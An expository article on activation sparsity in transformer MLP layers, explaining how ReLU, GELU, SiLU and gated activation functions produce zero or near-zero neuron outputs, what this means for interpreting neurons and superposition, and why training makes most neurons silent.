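# Activation Sparsity, GELU and the Interpretability of Neurons

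## Neurons, activation functions and the kinds of sparsity

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model represents each token by a long vector of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds to that vector. Attention layers move information between tokens. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, also called feed-forward layers, process each token's vector separately. Each MLP layer computes a longer intermediate vector, whose coordinates are the layer's neurons. On any given token, most neurons in a trained model output zero or a number close to it, which researchers call activation sparsity.

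Engineers care about activation sparsity because a program can skip the arithmetic for neurons that contribute nothing. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a model computes internally, care because if a neuron is inactive on nearly all text, the few passages that activate it seem to be a clue to what it represents. It is less clear how good a clue they are, partly because "sparse" has several meanings.

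### One layer as a sum over neurons

Let x be the vector of length d that enters the layer. Leaving out bias terms, the layer computes

y = W_out · φ(W_in · x)

The matrix W_in turns x into the hidden vector, and the activation function φ acts on each entry separately. W_out then turns the result back into a vector of length d, which the model adds to the residual stream. The hidden vector is often four times as long as x. Each matrix then has 4d² entries, so the MLP layer has 8d², compared with 4d² for an attention layer. This is why *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) gives the MLP layers' share of a transformer's parameters as two-thirds.

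One can write the same layer as a sum with one term per neuron:

y = Σᵢ φ(wᵢ · x) vᵢ

Here wᵢ, the neuron's input vector, is the i-th row of W_in, and vᵢ, its output vector, is the i-th column of W_out. The neuron's pre-activation, wᵢ · x, is large when x points in much the same direction as wᵢ. The activation function turns it into the post-activation value, which sets how much of vᵢ the layer adds. When this value is zero, the neuron contributes nothing.

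Geva and colleagues call the input vectors keys and the output vectors values. They studied a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer and found the training passages that produced the highest post-activation values for a random sample of neurons. One first-layer neuron's top passages ended in the word "substitutes", and one last-layer neuron's top passages were about television shows. For one neuron in layer 15, the output vector's top next word was "each", which was the actual next word in 68% of that neuron's top 50 passages. Single neurons seldom determine a prediction, though. In every layer, on at least about 68% of examples, the layer's top word was the top word of none of its neurons.

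### Activation functions and gated layers

Three activation functions matter for language models:

- ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which passes positive numbers through and sets negative ones to zero.
- GELU(z) = z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.
- SiLU(z) = z·sigmoid(z), where the sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Many papers call it Swish.

GELU and SiLU are smooth functions similar to ReLU, but they give small negative outputs for negative inputs. They also closely resemble each other. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Softmax Linear Units* that z·sigmoid(1.7z) is a good approximation to GELU.

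The original transformer of 2017 used ReLU. GELU, which Hendrycks and Gimpel had proposed in 2016, then became a common replacement, and Elhage and colleagues could still describe it in mid-2022 as the function that modern transformers often use. By then a larger change was under way. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested layers with three matrices instead of two:

y = W_down((W_up x) ⊙ φ(W_gate x))

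The layer computes two hidden vectors, passes one of them (the gate) through the activation function φ, and multiplies the two entry by entry (⊙). It is called a SwiGLU layer when φ is SiLU and a GEGLU layer when φ is GELU. Shazeer cut the hidden width from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the parameter count fixed, trained each variant on the same text-filling task, and compared log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error. Replacing ReLU with GELU in the ordinary layer changed the error very little (1.677 against 1.679). Gating lowered it to 1.633 for GEGLU and 1.636 for SwiGLU. Shazeer offered no explanation and credited the result to "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood.

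Gated layers spread anyway. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted SwiGLU. Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 later adopted it too, and Google's Gemma models use GEGLU. Most current language models therefore have gated layers that use SiLU or GELU.

*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes a neuron in a gated layer as having two input vectors, one for the gate and one for the up-projection, and an output vector. The neuron's post-activation value is the product of the activated gate and the up-projection, and it can be large and positive or large and negative. If the gate's pre-activation is 3, SiLU gives about 2.86, so an up-projection of 2 produces a post-activation value of about 5.7 and an up-projection of −2 produces about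 −5.7. The same neuron therefore adds its output vector on some tokens and subtracts it on others, and an account of what the neuron means has to cover both cases. If the gate's pre-activation is −5, SiLU gives about −0.03, and the neuron adds almost nothing with either up-projection.

### What can be sparse

The table below gives invented post-activation values for a GELU layer of six neurons, A to F, on a six-token sentence. Entries of 0.00 are tiny values rounded to zero. A neuron counts as silent on a token if its value is within 0.1 of zero.

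| Token | A | B | C | D | E | F | Silent neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1.4 | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.05 | 0.00 | 5 of 6 |
| blue | 0.9 | 2.1 | −0.03 | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.01 | 4 of 6 |
| car | 1.1 | 0.00 | 1.7 | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.02 | 4 of 6 |
| left | 1.3 | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.02 | 1.6 | 0.00 | 4 of 6 |
| on | 0.8 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.06 | 5 of 6 |
| Tuesday | 1.2 | 0.00 | 1.5 | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.03 | 4 of 6 |
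| Silent tokens | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 26 of 36 |

**Population sparsity** is the share of a layer's neurons that are inactive on one token, so it is computed for each row. It is high in every row here, with at least four of the six neurons inactive. In the ReLU model that Geva and colleagues examined, a typical example activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, so population sparsity was between 50% and 90%.

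**Lifetime sparsity** is the share of tokens on which one neuron is silent, so it describes a column. *Towards Understanding Sparse Filtering* (2016) notes that it is also called selectivity. Neuron B has high lifetime sparsity. Neuron A has none because it fires on every token, even though most neurons in its layer are silent at any moment. Neurons D and F never fire, and real models have many such dead neurons. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that in some early layers of a 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of neurons never activated on a large and varied body of text.

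Averaged over the whole table, population sparsity and lifetime sparsity are both 72%, because both averages count the same 26 silent cells out of 36. The average doesn't show how the silent cells are distributed among the neurons. A layer that is 90% sparse could have every neuron firing on a tenth of tokens, or a tenth of the neurons firing on every token and the rest dead.

Neuroscientists, who worked with this pair of concepts on brain recordings, often use a graded measure instead of a cutoff. *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* applies one by Vinje and Gallant to both rows and columns:

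S = (1 − (mean of r)² / (mean of r²)) / (1 − 1/n)

Here r runs over the n responses being measured. S is 0 when all responses are equal and 1 when only one is nonzero. With the tiny entries set to zero, the row for "blue" scores 0.86 and the column for neuron A scores 0.04. This table is made up, but *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development* reports that population and lifetime sparseness correlate surprisingly poorly under some coding schemes.

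**Exact sparsity** means values that equal zero, and **approximate sparsity** means values that are only small. Every silent entry in the table comes from a negative pre-activation, which ReLU would have turned into exactly 0 but GELU turns into a small nonzero value. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, stress that methods built for ReLU networks transfer poorly because current models contain many near-zero values but have no mechanism that produces true zeros. Calling a GELU neuron silent therefore requires choosing a cutoff, such as the 0.1 used here.

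**Feature sparsity** describes how rarely a property occurs in the data. The property "this token is a colour word" holds for one of the six tokens and for a smaller share of tokens in ordinary text. These frequencies don't depend on the layer's activation function or on any other part of the model. A rare property doesn't have to produce a rarely firing neuron, because a model could mark colour words by small shifts in many neurons that are always active.

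### Features and the neurons that respond to them

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "the text is in Korean". This definition is loose. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three candidates: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. It uses the third, which it concedes is slightly circular. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, adds the causal condition that strengthening or suppressing the model's representation of a feature should change the model's behaviour accordingly.

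A monosemantic neuron responds to only one feature, even when it activates weakly. Barez and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a neuron whose value is large on the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere. Changing that value would push the output towards or away from blue-related concepts. The best-documented real examples come from image models. Cammarata and colleagues used seven lines of evidence to argue that certain neurons in a vision network detect curves.

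A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. *Softmax Linear Units* describes one that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. Elhage and colleagues say they cannot rule out that the three have something hidden in common, but they find it simpler to suppose that the network has grouped unrelated things together. In their experience, polysemantic neurons are especially common in transformer language models.

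### Why the coordinates of an MLP layer are special

When we ask what a single neuron means, we assume that the coordinates of the hidden vector are worth examining individually. For many vectors inside a network they are not, because the choice of coordinates is arbitrary. For example, we can apply a rotation to every matrix that writes to the residual stream and the inverse rotation to every matrix that takes input from it. The model's output stays the same, but each coordinate of the residual stream is now a mixture of the old ones.

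The hidden vector of an MLP layer can't be rotated without changing what the layer computes, because the activation function acts on each coordinate separately. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0), and rotating that by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). Rotating before applying ReLU gives (1.41, 0) instead. Coordinates that the architecture singles out in this way form a privileged basis. GELU and SiLU have the same effect, as does the entry-by-entry product in a gated layer.

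A privileged basis encourages features to align with neurons but does not guarantee that they will. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that the residual stream's coordinates differ from random directions in trained models, although the rotation argument implies they should not. They tentatively attributed this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales its updates separately for each coordinate. The architecture itself still gives no reason to read the residual stream coordinate by coordinate.

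### Superposition, and the question about silent neurons

If the architecture favours features that line up with neurons, polysemantic neurons need explaining. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. In one example from *Toy Models of Superposition*, a network had two dimensions in which to store five features. When the features were always present, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

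Superposition remains a hypothesis for full-sized language models, as Barez and colleagues emphasise. They cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Finding a polysemantic neuron therefore does not establish superposition.

Researchers who accept the hypothesis often train a sparse autoencoder instead of interpreting individual neurons. This separate network approximates a model's activation vector h as a weighted sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary, h ≈ Dz, where the columns of D are the items and the entries of z are their weights. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the entries in z, so most of those entries end up at zero, though h itself may be dense. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*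 (2025) questions how much this method improves on interpreting the MLP layer's own neurons.

A mostly silent neuron may or may not have a single meaning. If a neuron fires on only one token in a thousand, it has few chances to respond to unrelated features, which suggests a single meaning. But rare features seldom occur on the same token, so two of them can share a neuron with little risk of confusion. In the table, neuron B fires on a colour word, while neuron C fires on a vehicle and a day of the week. Their lifetime sparsities are 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, but a reader couldn't tell from those figures alone which neuron has a single meaning.

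## How GELU produces values near zero

In the table of six hypothetical neurons, ReLU would have turned every small negative entry into exactly 0. GELU leaves these entries nonzero because its inventors defined it as the average output of a gate that randomly passes or blocks its input.

### From a random gate to a smooth function

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, began with two operations that both multiply a neuron's input by 0 or 1. ReLU multiplies it by 1 if it is positive and by 0 if it is negative. Dropout, a training technique that switches neurons off at random, multiplies by 0 or 1 without regard to the input. Hendrycks and Gimpel combined the two into a random gate m that is more likely to be open when the input x is larger:

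m = 1 with probability Φ(x), and m = 0 with probability 1 − Φ(x)

GELU uses the normal distribution's cumulative distribution function, Φ, because neuron inputs tend to follow a normal distribution. If the inputs are standard normal, Φ(x) is also the share of inputs below x, so the random gate is more likely to pass inputs that are large for that neuron. Networks that used this gate as their only nonlinearity were competitive on handwritten digit and speech tasks.

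Usually, though, a network should give the same output every time it sees the same input. So Hendrycks and Gimpel replaced the random product m·x with its expected value:

GELU(x) = Φ(x)·x + (1 − Φ(x))·0 = xΦ(x)

GELU returns the average output of a random gate that passes its input when open and outputs 0 when closed. At x = −1, the gate opens with probability 0.159, so the average is −0.159. At x = −3, the gate opens about once in 740 draws, and the average is about −0.004. The average never reaches exactly zero for a negative input, because the gate always has some chance of opening.

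Computing Φ exactly was inconvenient, so the paper also gives two approximations:

GELU(x) ≈ 0.5x(1 + tanh[√(2/π)(x + 0.044715x³)])

GELU(x) ≈ x·sigmoid(1.702x)

Hendrycks and Gimpel used the tanh version in all their experiments. The tanh and sigmoid versions differ little for most purposes, but they differ where a neuron's output is near zero. At x = −2, the exact GELU value is −0.0455, the tanh formula gives −0.0454, and the sigmoid formula gives −0.064. If "near zero" means an absolute value below 0.05, this neuron's output is near zero with the tanh formula but not with the sigmoid formula.

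Hendrycks and Gimpel argued for GELU on the basis of its accuracy, without reference to interpretability. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, the median error was 7.89% with GELU and 8.16% with ReLU. On part-of-speech tagging of tweets, it was 12.57% with GELU and 12.67% with ReLU. They suggested that GELU's curvature might make complicated functions easier to approximate, but they didn't test that explanation separately.

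Like GELU, SiLU was not chosen to make neurons sparse or easy to interpret. Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2017), in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed it for agents that play Tetris and Atari games. Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017), in *Searching for Activation Functions*, then found the more general form x·sigmoid(βx) through an automated search that scored candidate functions on validation accuracy.

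### The shape of the curve

The table gives the three functions at six inputs, along with the slope of GELU, which matters for training.

| x | ReLU(x) | GELU(x) | SiLU(x) | Slope of GELU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.142 | −0.012 |
| −2 | 0 | −0.046 | −0.238 | −0.085 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.159 | −0.269 | −0.083 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.841 | 0.731 | 1.083 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.954 | 1.762 | 1.085 |

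For large positive inputs, all three functions return roughly the input. As the input decreases below zero, GELU falls to a minimum and then rises back towards zero. *GELU Activation Function in Deep Learning* (2023) puts the minimum at about −0.17, near x = −0.75. SiLU's minimum is lower and occurs at a more negative input. Elfwing and colleagues give it as about −0.28, near x = −1.28.

GELU maps every negative input to a value between −0.17 and 0. Because the curve goes down and comes back up, two quite different pre-activations can produce the same output. For example, −0.11 and −1.95 both give about −0.05. A neuron at −0.11 is close to firing and one at −1.95 is well below that point, but the post-activation value alone doesn't distinguish them.

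GELU approaches zero much faster than SiLU as x becomes more negative. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) shows that, for negative x, |GELU(x)| is always less than φ(x), the height of the normal bell curve at x. The bell curve falls off like e^(−x²/2), whereas SiLU's gate falls off only like eˣ. At x = −5, GELU returns about −0.0000014 and SiLU returns −0.033. To the left of each function's minimum, the output is within 0.05 of zero when the pre-activation is below −1.95 for GELU and below about −4.49 for SiLU.

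Much of this difference comes from scale. The sigmoid approximation implies that SiLU(z) is roughly 1.7·GELU(z/1.7), which is GELU stretched by 1.7 both horizontally and vertically. A network can learn larger or smaller weights to compensate. A fixed cut-off of 0.05 is therefore a stricter test for a SiLU layer than for a GELU layer, even if the two layers compute nearly the same function.

GELU and SiLU return exactly zero only at x = 0. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) examined the activation functions of 18 modern language models and found that all of them used SiLU, GELU or their gated versions. These functions are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. A real-analytic function that is zero over an interval must be zero everywhere, so none of these functions can have a flat region at zero like ReLU's.

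Ramachandran and colleagues' version of SiLU has an adjustable parameter, β, which allows a small test of whether training tends to produce such a region. With β = 0 the function is the straight line x/2, and as β grows it approaches ReLU. When they trained an image model to learn its own β values, the values spread between 0 and 1.5 with a peak near 1. Training mostly did not sharpen the curve towards ReLU, at least in that model.

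### Why a quiet neuron can still learn

Training adjusts a neuron's input weights using the chain rule, which multiplies the error signal by the slope of the activation function. ReLU's slope is 0 for negative inputs, so a token that gives the neuron a negative pre-activation has no effect on those weights. If every token in the training data does this, the weights get no gradient, a problem known as a dying ReLU.

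The product rule gives GELU's slope:

GELU′(x) = Φ(x) + xφ(x)

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) derives the range of GELU's slope. The slope's derivative is φ(x)(2 − x²), which changes sign at x = ±√2, so the slope has its maximum of about 1.129 at √2 and its minimum of about −0.129 at −√2. The slope is zero at the bottom of GELU's dip, near x = −0.75. At x = −2 it is −0.085, so about a twelfth of the error signal passes through with its sign reversed.

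To the left of the dip, GELU's slope is negative, so gradient descent raises a neuron's output by lowering its pre-activation. For example, if the pre-activation on some token is −2 and a higher output would reduce the model's error, gradient descent lowers the pre-activation further, and the output rises from −0.046 towards 0. If a lower output would reduce the error, gradient descent raises the pre-activation, but only as far as the bottom of the dip, where the slope is zero. Small gradient steps on that one token therefore won't make the neuron fire. However, other tokens use the same weights, and their gradients can move the pre-activation past the dip.

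The gradient also approaches zero for very negative inputs. At x = −5 the slope is around −0.000007, so a GELU neuron whose input is that negative on every token is nearly as stuck as a dead ReLU neuron. Elfwing and colleagues saw a possible advantage in the dip, describing SiLU's minimum as a "soft floor" that discourages large weights.

### How many outputs are near zero

How sparse a layer is depends on both the GELU curve and the distribution of the layer's pre-activations. In one hypothetical layer, the pre-activations follow N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In another, they follow N(−2,1), which has the same standard deviation but a mean of −2. An output counts as "near zero" here if its absolute value is under 0.05.

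GELU's output meets this test when the pre-activation is between about −0.110 and 0.093 or below about −1.949. In a layer with N(0,1) pre-activations, 8.1% fall in the middle range and 2.6% in the lower one, for a total of 10.6%. In a layer with N(−2,1) pre-activations, the shares are 1.1% and 52.0%, for a total of 53.2%. Both totals were calculated before rounding. ReLU outputs exactly zero for every pre-activation that is not positive, which is 50% of them in the first layer and 97.7% in the second.

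The two GELU layers differ both in how many near-zero outputs they produce and in how those outputs arise. In the first layer, three-quarters of them come from pre-activations close to zero, where a slightly larger input would have produced a clear positive value. In the second, nearly all come from pre-activations far below zero, where a small change in the input makes little difference. Only the outputs from pre-activations far below zero resemble those of inactive neurons in a ReLU network.

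These percentages depend heavily on the cut-off:

| Cut-off | GELU, N(0,1) | GELU, N(−2,1) | SiLU, N(0,1) | SiLU, N(−2,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.0% | 25.2% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.05 | 10.6% | 53.2% | 8.0% | 1.7% |
| 0.1 | 23.5% | 71.6% | 16.2% | 8.6% |
| 0.2 | 62.5% | 99.0% | 34.9% | 40.9% |

With a cut-off of 0.05, most outputs of the first GELU layer count as active, and about half of the second layer's count as near zero. With a cut-off of 0.2, most of the first layer's outputs and almost all of the second's count as near zero. The change is large because GELU's output dips below zero for negative pre-activations but never goes below −0.17, so any cut-off above 0.17 counts all of these outputs as near zero. A cut-off of 0.05 excludes most of this dip, where more than 40% of each layer's outputs lie.

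Moving the centre of the pre-activations down to −2 makes the SiLU layer less sparse at the 0.05 cut-off, because most pre-activations then land in SiLU's wide dip. The same shift makes the GELU layer five times as sparse. A published sparsity figure for a smooth activation function therefore means little without the cut-off and the name of the function.

The share of near-zero values under GELU also depends on the spread of the pre-activations. If the first layer's standard deviation were 3 instead of 1, that share would rise from 10.6% to about 28%, because more pre-activations would fall past the dip. ReLU's share of exact zeros would stay at 50%, since stretching a distribution around zero doesn't change any signs.

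GELU maps negative inputs to small outputs, but training determines how many inputs are negative and by how much. A layer's bias terms are one way to shift these inputs. With a bias b, which the earlier formulas left out, the pre-activation is w · x + b, so a bias of −2 shifts its distribution from N(0,1) to N(−2,1). In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) measured input weights and biases in seven Pythia models, a family of GELU language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Large input weights together with large negative biases were most common in the early layers.

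Pre-activations are not always normally distributed. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) examines neurons whose pre-activations depart furthest from a normal distribution. The main peak was below zero for one such neuron in OPT-1.3B, a ReLU model, and near zero for one in Pythia 1.4B, a GELU model. The Pythia neuron also had several distinct peaks on the negative side. ReLU would have output zero for all of these peaks, but GELU preserves some of the differences between them as small differences in output. These neurons were chosen for being unusual, so they don't show what a typical neuron looks like. In an image network trained with SiLU, Ramachandran and colleagues found that a large percentage of pre-activations fell between −5 and 0, the range that contains the dip.

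The shape of the GELU curve does not by itself explain why training tends to push pre-activations down, or establish whether the resulting small values affect the network's output.

### Near-zero values in gated layers

In a gated layer the post-activation value is a product:

s = u · SiLU(g)

In a SwiGLU layer, a neuron's activation is SiLU(g) · u, where g is the gate's pre-activation and u is the up-projection. The product is small if either factor is small enough. At g = 3, an up-projection of 0.01 gives an activation of only 0.029. But a strongly negative g doesn't guarantee an activation near zero. At g = −5, an up-projection of 8 still gives −0.27.

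In an ordinary GELU layer, a negative value always comes from a negative pre-activation and is never below −0.17. In a gated layer, the sign also depends on the up-projection. When the gate is open, the value has the same sign as the up-projection, as in the earlier example, but a slightly negative gate reverses it. For example, g = −1 gives −0.27, so an up-projection of −2 produces +0.54. Gerstner and Schütze point out that this can switch a neuron's behaviour. If a neuron normally strengthens a concept already present in the residual stream when some condition holds, it will weaken that concept when the gate is slightly negative.

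They also note that reversing the signs of both a gated neuron's up-projection input vector and its output vector leaves the layer's output unchanged but flips the sign of every post-activation value of that neuron. Whether a gated neuron's value is positive or negative therefore depends partly on chance during training, so a test for near-zero values has to use their absolute value.

Multiplying two factors generally produces more small values. If g and u are independent and both follow N(0,1), then by the 0.05 test SiLU(g) alone is near zero 8% of the time, but the product SiLU(g)·u is near zero about 24% of the time. If g follows N(−2,1) instead, the figures are 1.7% and about 23%. SiLU(g) is then usually around −0.2, so even a moderately small up-projection u brings the product within 0.05 of zero.

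The simple calculation assumes that a neuron's two factors are independent, which is a simplification. Gerstner and Schütze found many neurons whose gate and up-projection vectors are nearly at right angles yet seem to represent the same concept. The two factors of such a neuron would tend to be large on the same tokens.

*Prox* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same concentration around zero in several MLP layers of Qwen3-8B, a SwiGLU model. The entries of the vector entering each layer were roughly normally distributed. The products s had a much sharper peak at zero and longer tails, close to a Laplace distribution, whose density falls off exponentially on both sides of its peak. In an ideal Laplace distribution, the largest 30% of values account for 87.9% of the total squared size, compared with 78.3% in a normal distribution. Squared size is only a rough guide to a neuron's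 contribution, since each value multiplies a different output vector.

To decide which neurons to skip, some earlier methods looked only at the activated gate or only at the up-projection. Liu and colleagues argue that using either factor alone misranks neurons, because each carries only part of the information in their product. Their method estimates the product and compares its size with a threshold, set for each layer so that a target share of values, such as 70%, falls below it on average. This avoids picking an absolute number like 0.05, but it means the average sparsity is the researcher's choice and not a property of the model. The variation in sparsity from token to token still depends on the model. Within a typical layer, a token at the 10th percentile had about 64% of its neurons below the threshold, and one at the 90th percentile had about 81%.

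## Why most neurons are silent after training

Before training, a ReLU layer outputs zero for about half of its neurons on any token, because random weights produce roughly as many negative pre-activations as positive ones. Training raises that share far above half, although the usual training objective doesn't reward zeros. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You et al., 2023) documented this change in many models and tested several explanations for it.

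### Sparsity in ReLU transformers

Their main example was T5-Base, a language model trained to fill in missing stretches of web text. It has 12 encoder layers, which process the input, and 12 decoder layers, which produce the output, with 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer. At the start of training, about 50% of the post-activation values were nonzero. By the end, the average was 2.7%, or about 83 neurons per layer on each token, with a range from 1.1% in the sparsest layer to 12.0% in the densest. The percentages were almost the same on text from outside the training set.

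Li and colleagues ran 409,600 tokens through a trained T5-Base and counted how often each neuron in the first encoder layer fired. A few neurons fired on around half of the tokens, but about 93.5% fired on fewer than one in ten. Even the least active neuron fired on about 0.001% of tokens, or roughly four, and 99% of neurons fired on more than 1%. The other layers looked similar. In T5-Base, different tokens activate different small groups of neurons, whereas in the 66-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier, most neurons in some early layers never fired.

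Li and colleagues found the same thing in a vision transformer (ViT), which classifies images by treating small patches of them as tokens. They replaced ViT's usual GELU with ReLU so that they could count exact zeros without choosing a cut-off. This barely changed accuracy on a large image dataset (47.58%, against 47.78% with GELU). In the trained ViT, 6.3% of values were nonzero.

These percentages describe ReLU networks, and the evidence for GELU is less direct. Li and colleagues plotted the first-layer pre-activations of BERT, another language model, during training. With ReLU, their mean started at zero and quickly became negative, and GELU produced a similar distribution. So training moves a GELU layer toward the hypothetical N(−2,1) layer in the previous section, though the plots don't show what share of its outputs end up near zero. With tanh, which flattens out at −1 and 1, the distribution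 looked different and the network did not become sparse.

Larger T5 models were sparser. When Li and colleagues varied only the depth, less than 1% of values were nonzero in many middle layers of a 32-layer model. When they varied only the width, wider layers had a lower percentage of active neurons but a higher count. Other architectures were less sparse. In ResNets, a family of convolutional image networks, more than 10% of values were nonzero in every layer. In one type of layer in MLP-Mixer, an image network without attention, more than half were nonzero. Li and colleagues thought this was probably because those layers had only 384 neurons.

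### Three explanations based on the data

ViT becomes sparse even when its training labels are random. Li and colleagues randomised the labels to test whether sparsity comes from structure in the training data. A label such as "dog" groups many different pictures together, and a network that learns such groupings might need only a few neurons for each picture. If informative labels caused sparsity, randomising them should have made the network denser, but the share of active neurons fell as they randomised 50% and then 70% of the labels. With all labels random, the early layers became sparser still and the later layers became denser, but the share stayed below 10% in every layer.

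Li and colleagues also tested whether the sparsity comes from regularities in natural images, where neighbouring pixels tend to match and objects have typical shapes. A network might represent these regularities compactly even when the labels are useless. They replaced each image with random pixels, which have no such regularities. The first four layers became sparser and the last few became denser than with natural images, but every layer still had fewer than 10% nonzero values.

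A third possibility is that large networks have more capacity than they need. A network that sees the same finite dataset repeatedly can memorise it, even if the data is random, and might do so with only a few neurons per example. To prevent this, Li and colleagues generated a new random image and label for every training example, so that the network never saw the same pair twice. The first four layers again became sparser. However, in layers 4 to 7 (counting from zero), about 10% to 20% of values were nonzero, considerably more than in ordinary training.

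None of the three explanations accounts for most of the drop from 50%, but all three changes affected the result. Using endless data had the largest effect, which suggests that fitting a finite dataset contributes to sparsity in the middle layers. All three tests used image classifiers, so the percentages could differ for language models.

### Why the first training steps reduce activity

Because sparsity persisted under every change to the data, Li and colleagues looked for its cause in the training process. They proved that, in a randomly initialised network, gradient descent tends to reduce every positive activation in the last hidden layer. The proof is short for squared-error loss.

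Let a_i be the post-activation value of neuron i, v_i its output vector and y the target. The network's output is f = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, and the loss is

L = ½‖f − y‖²

The derivative of the loss with respect to a_i is

∂L/∂a_i = ⟨f − y, v_i⟩ = a_i‖v_i‖² + Σ_{j≠i} aⱼ⟨vⱼ, v_i⟩ − ⟨y, v_i⟩

At initialisation the output vectors are random, with mean zero, and are uncorrelated with each other. The earlier layers determine the activations, and the data determines the target, so neither depends on the output vectors. Averaged over the random choice of output vectors, the last two terms are therefore zero:

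E[∂L/∂a_i] = a_i · E‖v_i‖²

This expression is positive whenever a_i is positive, so gradient descent lowers a_i on average. An active ReLU neuron has slope 1, so the same expression also gives the derivative with respect to the pre-activation. Li and colleagues prove a similar result for cross-entropy, the loss that language models use.

An untrained neuron's output vector v_i points in a random direction, so its contribution to the output is noise. On average, this noise increases the squared error by ½a_i²·E‖v_i‖². Before the network has learned a useful direction for v_i, the quickest way to reduce this added error is to make the neuron less active.

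Because the expected derivative shrinks along with a_i, the argument explains why activations become smaller, but not directly why pre-activations become negative. Shared parameters can explain why they do. A neuron with a bias uses the same bias on every token. Each token on which a ReLU neuron is active pushes the bias down, and tokens on which it is silent have no effect. The neuron's pre-activations therefore fall on all tokens, including those on which they were already close to zero.

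Gradient descent also lowers the pre-activations of GELU neurons overall. The expected derivative of the loss with respect to a pre-activation z is GELU(z)·GELU′(z)·E‖v_i‖². At z = 1, the product of the first two factors is about 0.91, so descent lowers the pre-activation. Between −0.75 and 0, GELU's value is negative and its slope is positive, so descent raises the pre-activation, but the magnitude of the product never exceeds about 0.03. Tokens with clearly positive pre-activations therefore outweigh the others in the bias gradient, and the bias falls. This fits the negative shift that Li and colleagues saw in BERT.

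The proof applies only near initialisation. After the first update, the output vectors depend on the training targets, and the terms that averaged to zero may no longer do so. If a neuron's output vector now points in a useful direction, making the neuron more active can reduce the loss. Li and colleagues measured the share of nonzero values and found that it keeps falling for some time early in training and then stays fairly stable, but their theorem doesn't cover that period.

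### Flat minima, step size and noise

Later theories try to explain sparsity throughout training. Several rely on flat minima, which are settings of the weights where the loss is low and small changes to the weights barely raise it. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each update from a small random batch of data, tends to end up in flat minima because the noise in its updates can push the weights out of narrow ones.

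A connection between flatness and silent neurons follows from the chain rule. If a neuron has input vector w_i and pre-activation z_i, the gradient for its input weights on one token is

∂L/∂w_i = (∂L/∂a_i) · φ′(z_i) · x

This gradient is zero for a silent ReLU neuron, so the loss is sensitive to fewer weights when fewer neurons are active.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, turn this into an equation. For a ReLU network that processes one token at a time, adding up the squared gradients of all the input weights in a layer and averaging over the data gives

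average number of active neurons = F / (average of ‖x‖²(∂L/∂a_i)² over active neurons)

Here F is the average squared gradient. Peng and colleagues call it "augmented flatness" and show that with cross-entropy loss it equals a sum of two measures of curvature. A lower F means a flatter loss. For transformers, which apply the same weights to many tokens, they compute F as if each token had its own copy of the weights.

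The equation holds for any ReLU network, sparse or dense, so we can't use it to explain sparsity without knowing how its two parts change. Peng and colleagues measured both parts while training ViT on two image datasets. F rose during training, especially early on, so by this measure the loss became less flat. Activations still became sparser because the denominator rose faster. The denominator is large when a layer's inputs are large or when the loss depends strongly on the active neurons. The measurements therefore give only limited support to the idea that networks become sparse because their loss becomes flatter.

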